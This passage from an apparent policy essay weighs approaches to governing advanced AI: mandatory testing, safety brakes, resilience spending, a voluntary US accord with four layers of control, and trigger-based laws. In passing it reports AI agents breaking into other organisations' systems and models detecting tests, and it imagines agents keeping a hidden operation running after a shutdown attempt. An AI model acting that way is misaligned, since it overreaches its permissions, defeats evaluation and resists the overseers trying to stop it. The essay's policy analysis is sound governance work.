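- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards. So far, no one has to follow the guardrails, and they are too general to enforce. For example, "we can step in" could mean having a switch that works within a minute or just holding a meeting within a month.

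Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes laws that require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes limits on autonomous AI research that become stricter as systems become more capable and people direct them less. Governments would get legal authority in advance to respond to other dangerous capabilities, starting with demands for information and going as far as restricting a developer's computing power. Each high-consequence system would have a "safety brake" outside its control that can pause, isolate or terminate it.

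One argument for mandatory government testing is that a government can test for dangers that a company can't, because it holds secret information about weapons and attacks. A binding rule also stops a careful company from losing business to a careless one. Unlike a ban, mandatory testing lets systems that pass go ahead, so it preserves more of the benefits.

The main objection to tests before release is that they may come too late or miss the danger. A law that covered only releases wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test. Microsoft's proposed limits on internal research and its controls outside the model are more relevant to that case, but inspectors would need to see what happens inside a company. Some models also show signs of detecting tests, which makes a passing result harder to interpret.

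Testing rules may also favour large companies, since Microsoft could meet them more easily than a small laboratory could. The US government already uses a secret framework to review models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Publishing the criteria would help, though a government has to keep some test questions secret for the tests to be meaningful.

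### Resilience first

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) rejects both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. The three authors, two of whom wrote the essay that treats AI as normal technology, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities, and they see a growing gap between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

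Resilience has the advantage of working whatever caused the failure. Suppose a $200 million programme of backup systems cuts the cost of a $100 billion breakdown in hospitals and power supplies by 30%. The programme breaks even at the same 0.67% chance of a breakdown, but that chance now includes breakdowns caused by criminals, storms and ordinary software faults. If those causes already have a 1% chance of producing such a breakdown, the programme is worth its cost even to someone who thinks AI systems will never get out of control. It also doesn't require anyone to recall a model that people have already downloaded, or to trust a company's account of its own safety.

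Resilience can make prevention less urgent. If the programme halved the cost of an accident, the $200 million preventive measure would break even at a 1.3% chance of an accident instead of 0.67%. A government should therefore not add the benefits of the two as if they were independent.

Resilience can't help if a disaster leaves nobody able to recover, which is what supporters of a ban fear most. Resilience also takes years to build. At the pace the AI Security Institute measured, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone would double at least 12 times during a five-year programme. That pace may not continue, and a longer hacking task isn't the same as more damage, but a programme designed for today's agents could be out of date before it is finished. Kapoor and his co-authors can answer that laws and tests have the same problem, and that spare nurses and paper order forms don't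 go out of date.

### Voluntary cooperation with light regulation

A US executive order of June 2026 made it official policy to promote AI innovation and security "by working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

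The order that President Trump signed on 29 September did something much smaller. It replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms. On the same day, he and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

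1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

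This structure is sensible, and a company that followed it carefully might have connected the warning signs that OpenAI's teams saw separately. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

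Supporters of light regulation can fairly argue that companies understand their systems better than any agency does and can change a safety practice in a week, while a bad law may last for years. The Trump administration also argues that rules would slow American companies while China keeps working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes exempting AI companies from liability because he thinks they will have good reason to prevent harm if they have to pay for it (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

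The main objection is that nobody enforces a promise, and lawsuits only partly make up for that. A company with $1 billion in assets can't pay for a $100 billion accident, so it can lose at most 1% of that amount. The $200 million measure is therefore worth the money to the company only if the chance of the accident is above 67%, compared with 0.67% for society. Liability works better on a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Even then, victims have to prove who caused the harm, and nobody can sue after a permanent loss of human control. Former President Barack Obama made a simpler objection, that governments don't treat airlines, drug companies or food companies this way.

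The American government has sometimes intervened directly. Scribner reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June, and that Mythos later returned in a limited form with more safeguards. The country had no mandatory national framework then and still has none. So companies already risk having the government shut down their models, without public rules on how to avoid it.

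### Measures that all four could accept

No group has offered a joint programme, but the proposals overlap more than the public argument suggests:

| Measure | Existing support | What remains in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Britain wants quick reports. Microsoft wants mandatory reports of critical incidents and protection for companies that share near misses. | Who sees the reports, and whether silence carries a penalty |
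| Outside checks on developers | Britain, Microsoft and the six signatories of the accord all want them. | Whether a failed check stops a release |
| Narrow permissions and a tested way to stop an agent | Microsoft proposes both. Britain wants people to be able to step in, and the accord's signatories want no unintended access. | Who verifies that the controls work |
| Stronger hospitals, networks and public services | Kapoor and his co-authors put resilience first. The June order aims to harden information systems, and Britain's budget included £500 million for testing AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. | Who pays |

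Supporters of a ban would think these measures are too little, but they have no obvious reason to vote against them. Reporting and rehearsals cost far less than delaying every advanced model, so they are the better place to start under the break-even calculation.

People could agree on a measure in the left-hand column without agreeing on what it requires. An outside check, for example, could mean that a company chooses its own auditor and keeps the findings private, or that it can't release a model until a public agency approves it. A government should therefore ask what happens after a bad result before it treats a measure as common ground.

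### What they really disagree about

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks AI is progressing fast. Burnham disagrees with Kapoor and his co-authors about whether AI can cause harm before organisations adopt it. Burnham describes a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, because OpenAI's agents broke into the company even though it had not adopted them. But Hugging Face also locked the agents out days before OpenAI worked out what was happening, which is what resilience is supposed to achieve.

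The evidence on how far to trust the companies is mixed. They have paused work and published embarrassing incidents. But Basu writes that, on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns several months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. In the same period, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. An accord that asks each company to supervise itself can work only if executives who ignore warnings start heeding them.

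Rivalry with China affects every position, including resilience, because a government that expects a contest may keep its weaknesses secret. The best American models are ahead of China's, but Johnson reports that cheaper Chinese models can sometimes do better because users can afford to have them process far more text on a task. Limiting the most advanced American models would not restrict these Chinese models. The American government also accuses Chinese companies of systematic distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. If that is true, slowing American development would slow Chinese development too, though nobody knows by how much. This weakens the claim that every month of caution gives China a month's advantage.

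A government is more likely to abuse emergency powers over AI if those powers become permanent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a whole department, and Microsoft's graduated measures could end in "stronger public control". The American task force on AI raises a related concern. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

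Light regulation still leaves decisions that affect everybody to a few companies whose executives nobody elected. Safeguards such as court review and published criteria slow a government down, and that delay matters more the faster one thinks AI is advancing.

### Agreeing on triggers

People who disagree about how likely a risk is may still agree on what would change their minds. A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as agents at an AI company keeping a hidden operation running for a week after the company has tried to shut it down. Once an independent body confirmed the event, a six-month halt to autonomous AI research would follow.

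Suppose a law requires a halt if a certain event occurs, and the halt would cost $250 billion. A sceptic who gives the event a 1% chance expects the law to cost $2.5 billion, a modest price for ending the argument. Someone who gives it a 50% chance expects the law to bring a halt when it is most needed. Each side can vote for the law because each expects to be right. Microsoft's proposal to establish legal authority in advance would make such a law possible, although it specifies stages of response rather than a particular trigger.

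The event has to be something inspectors can observe, and the company must not be the only one looking for it. A company facing a $250 billion halt has a strong incentive not to find a hidden operation, so the law would have to give inspectors access to its systems from the start. The sceptic would have to accept that access immediately, whatever he thinks the odds are.
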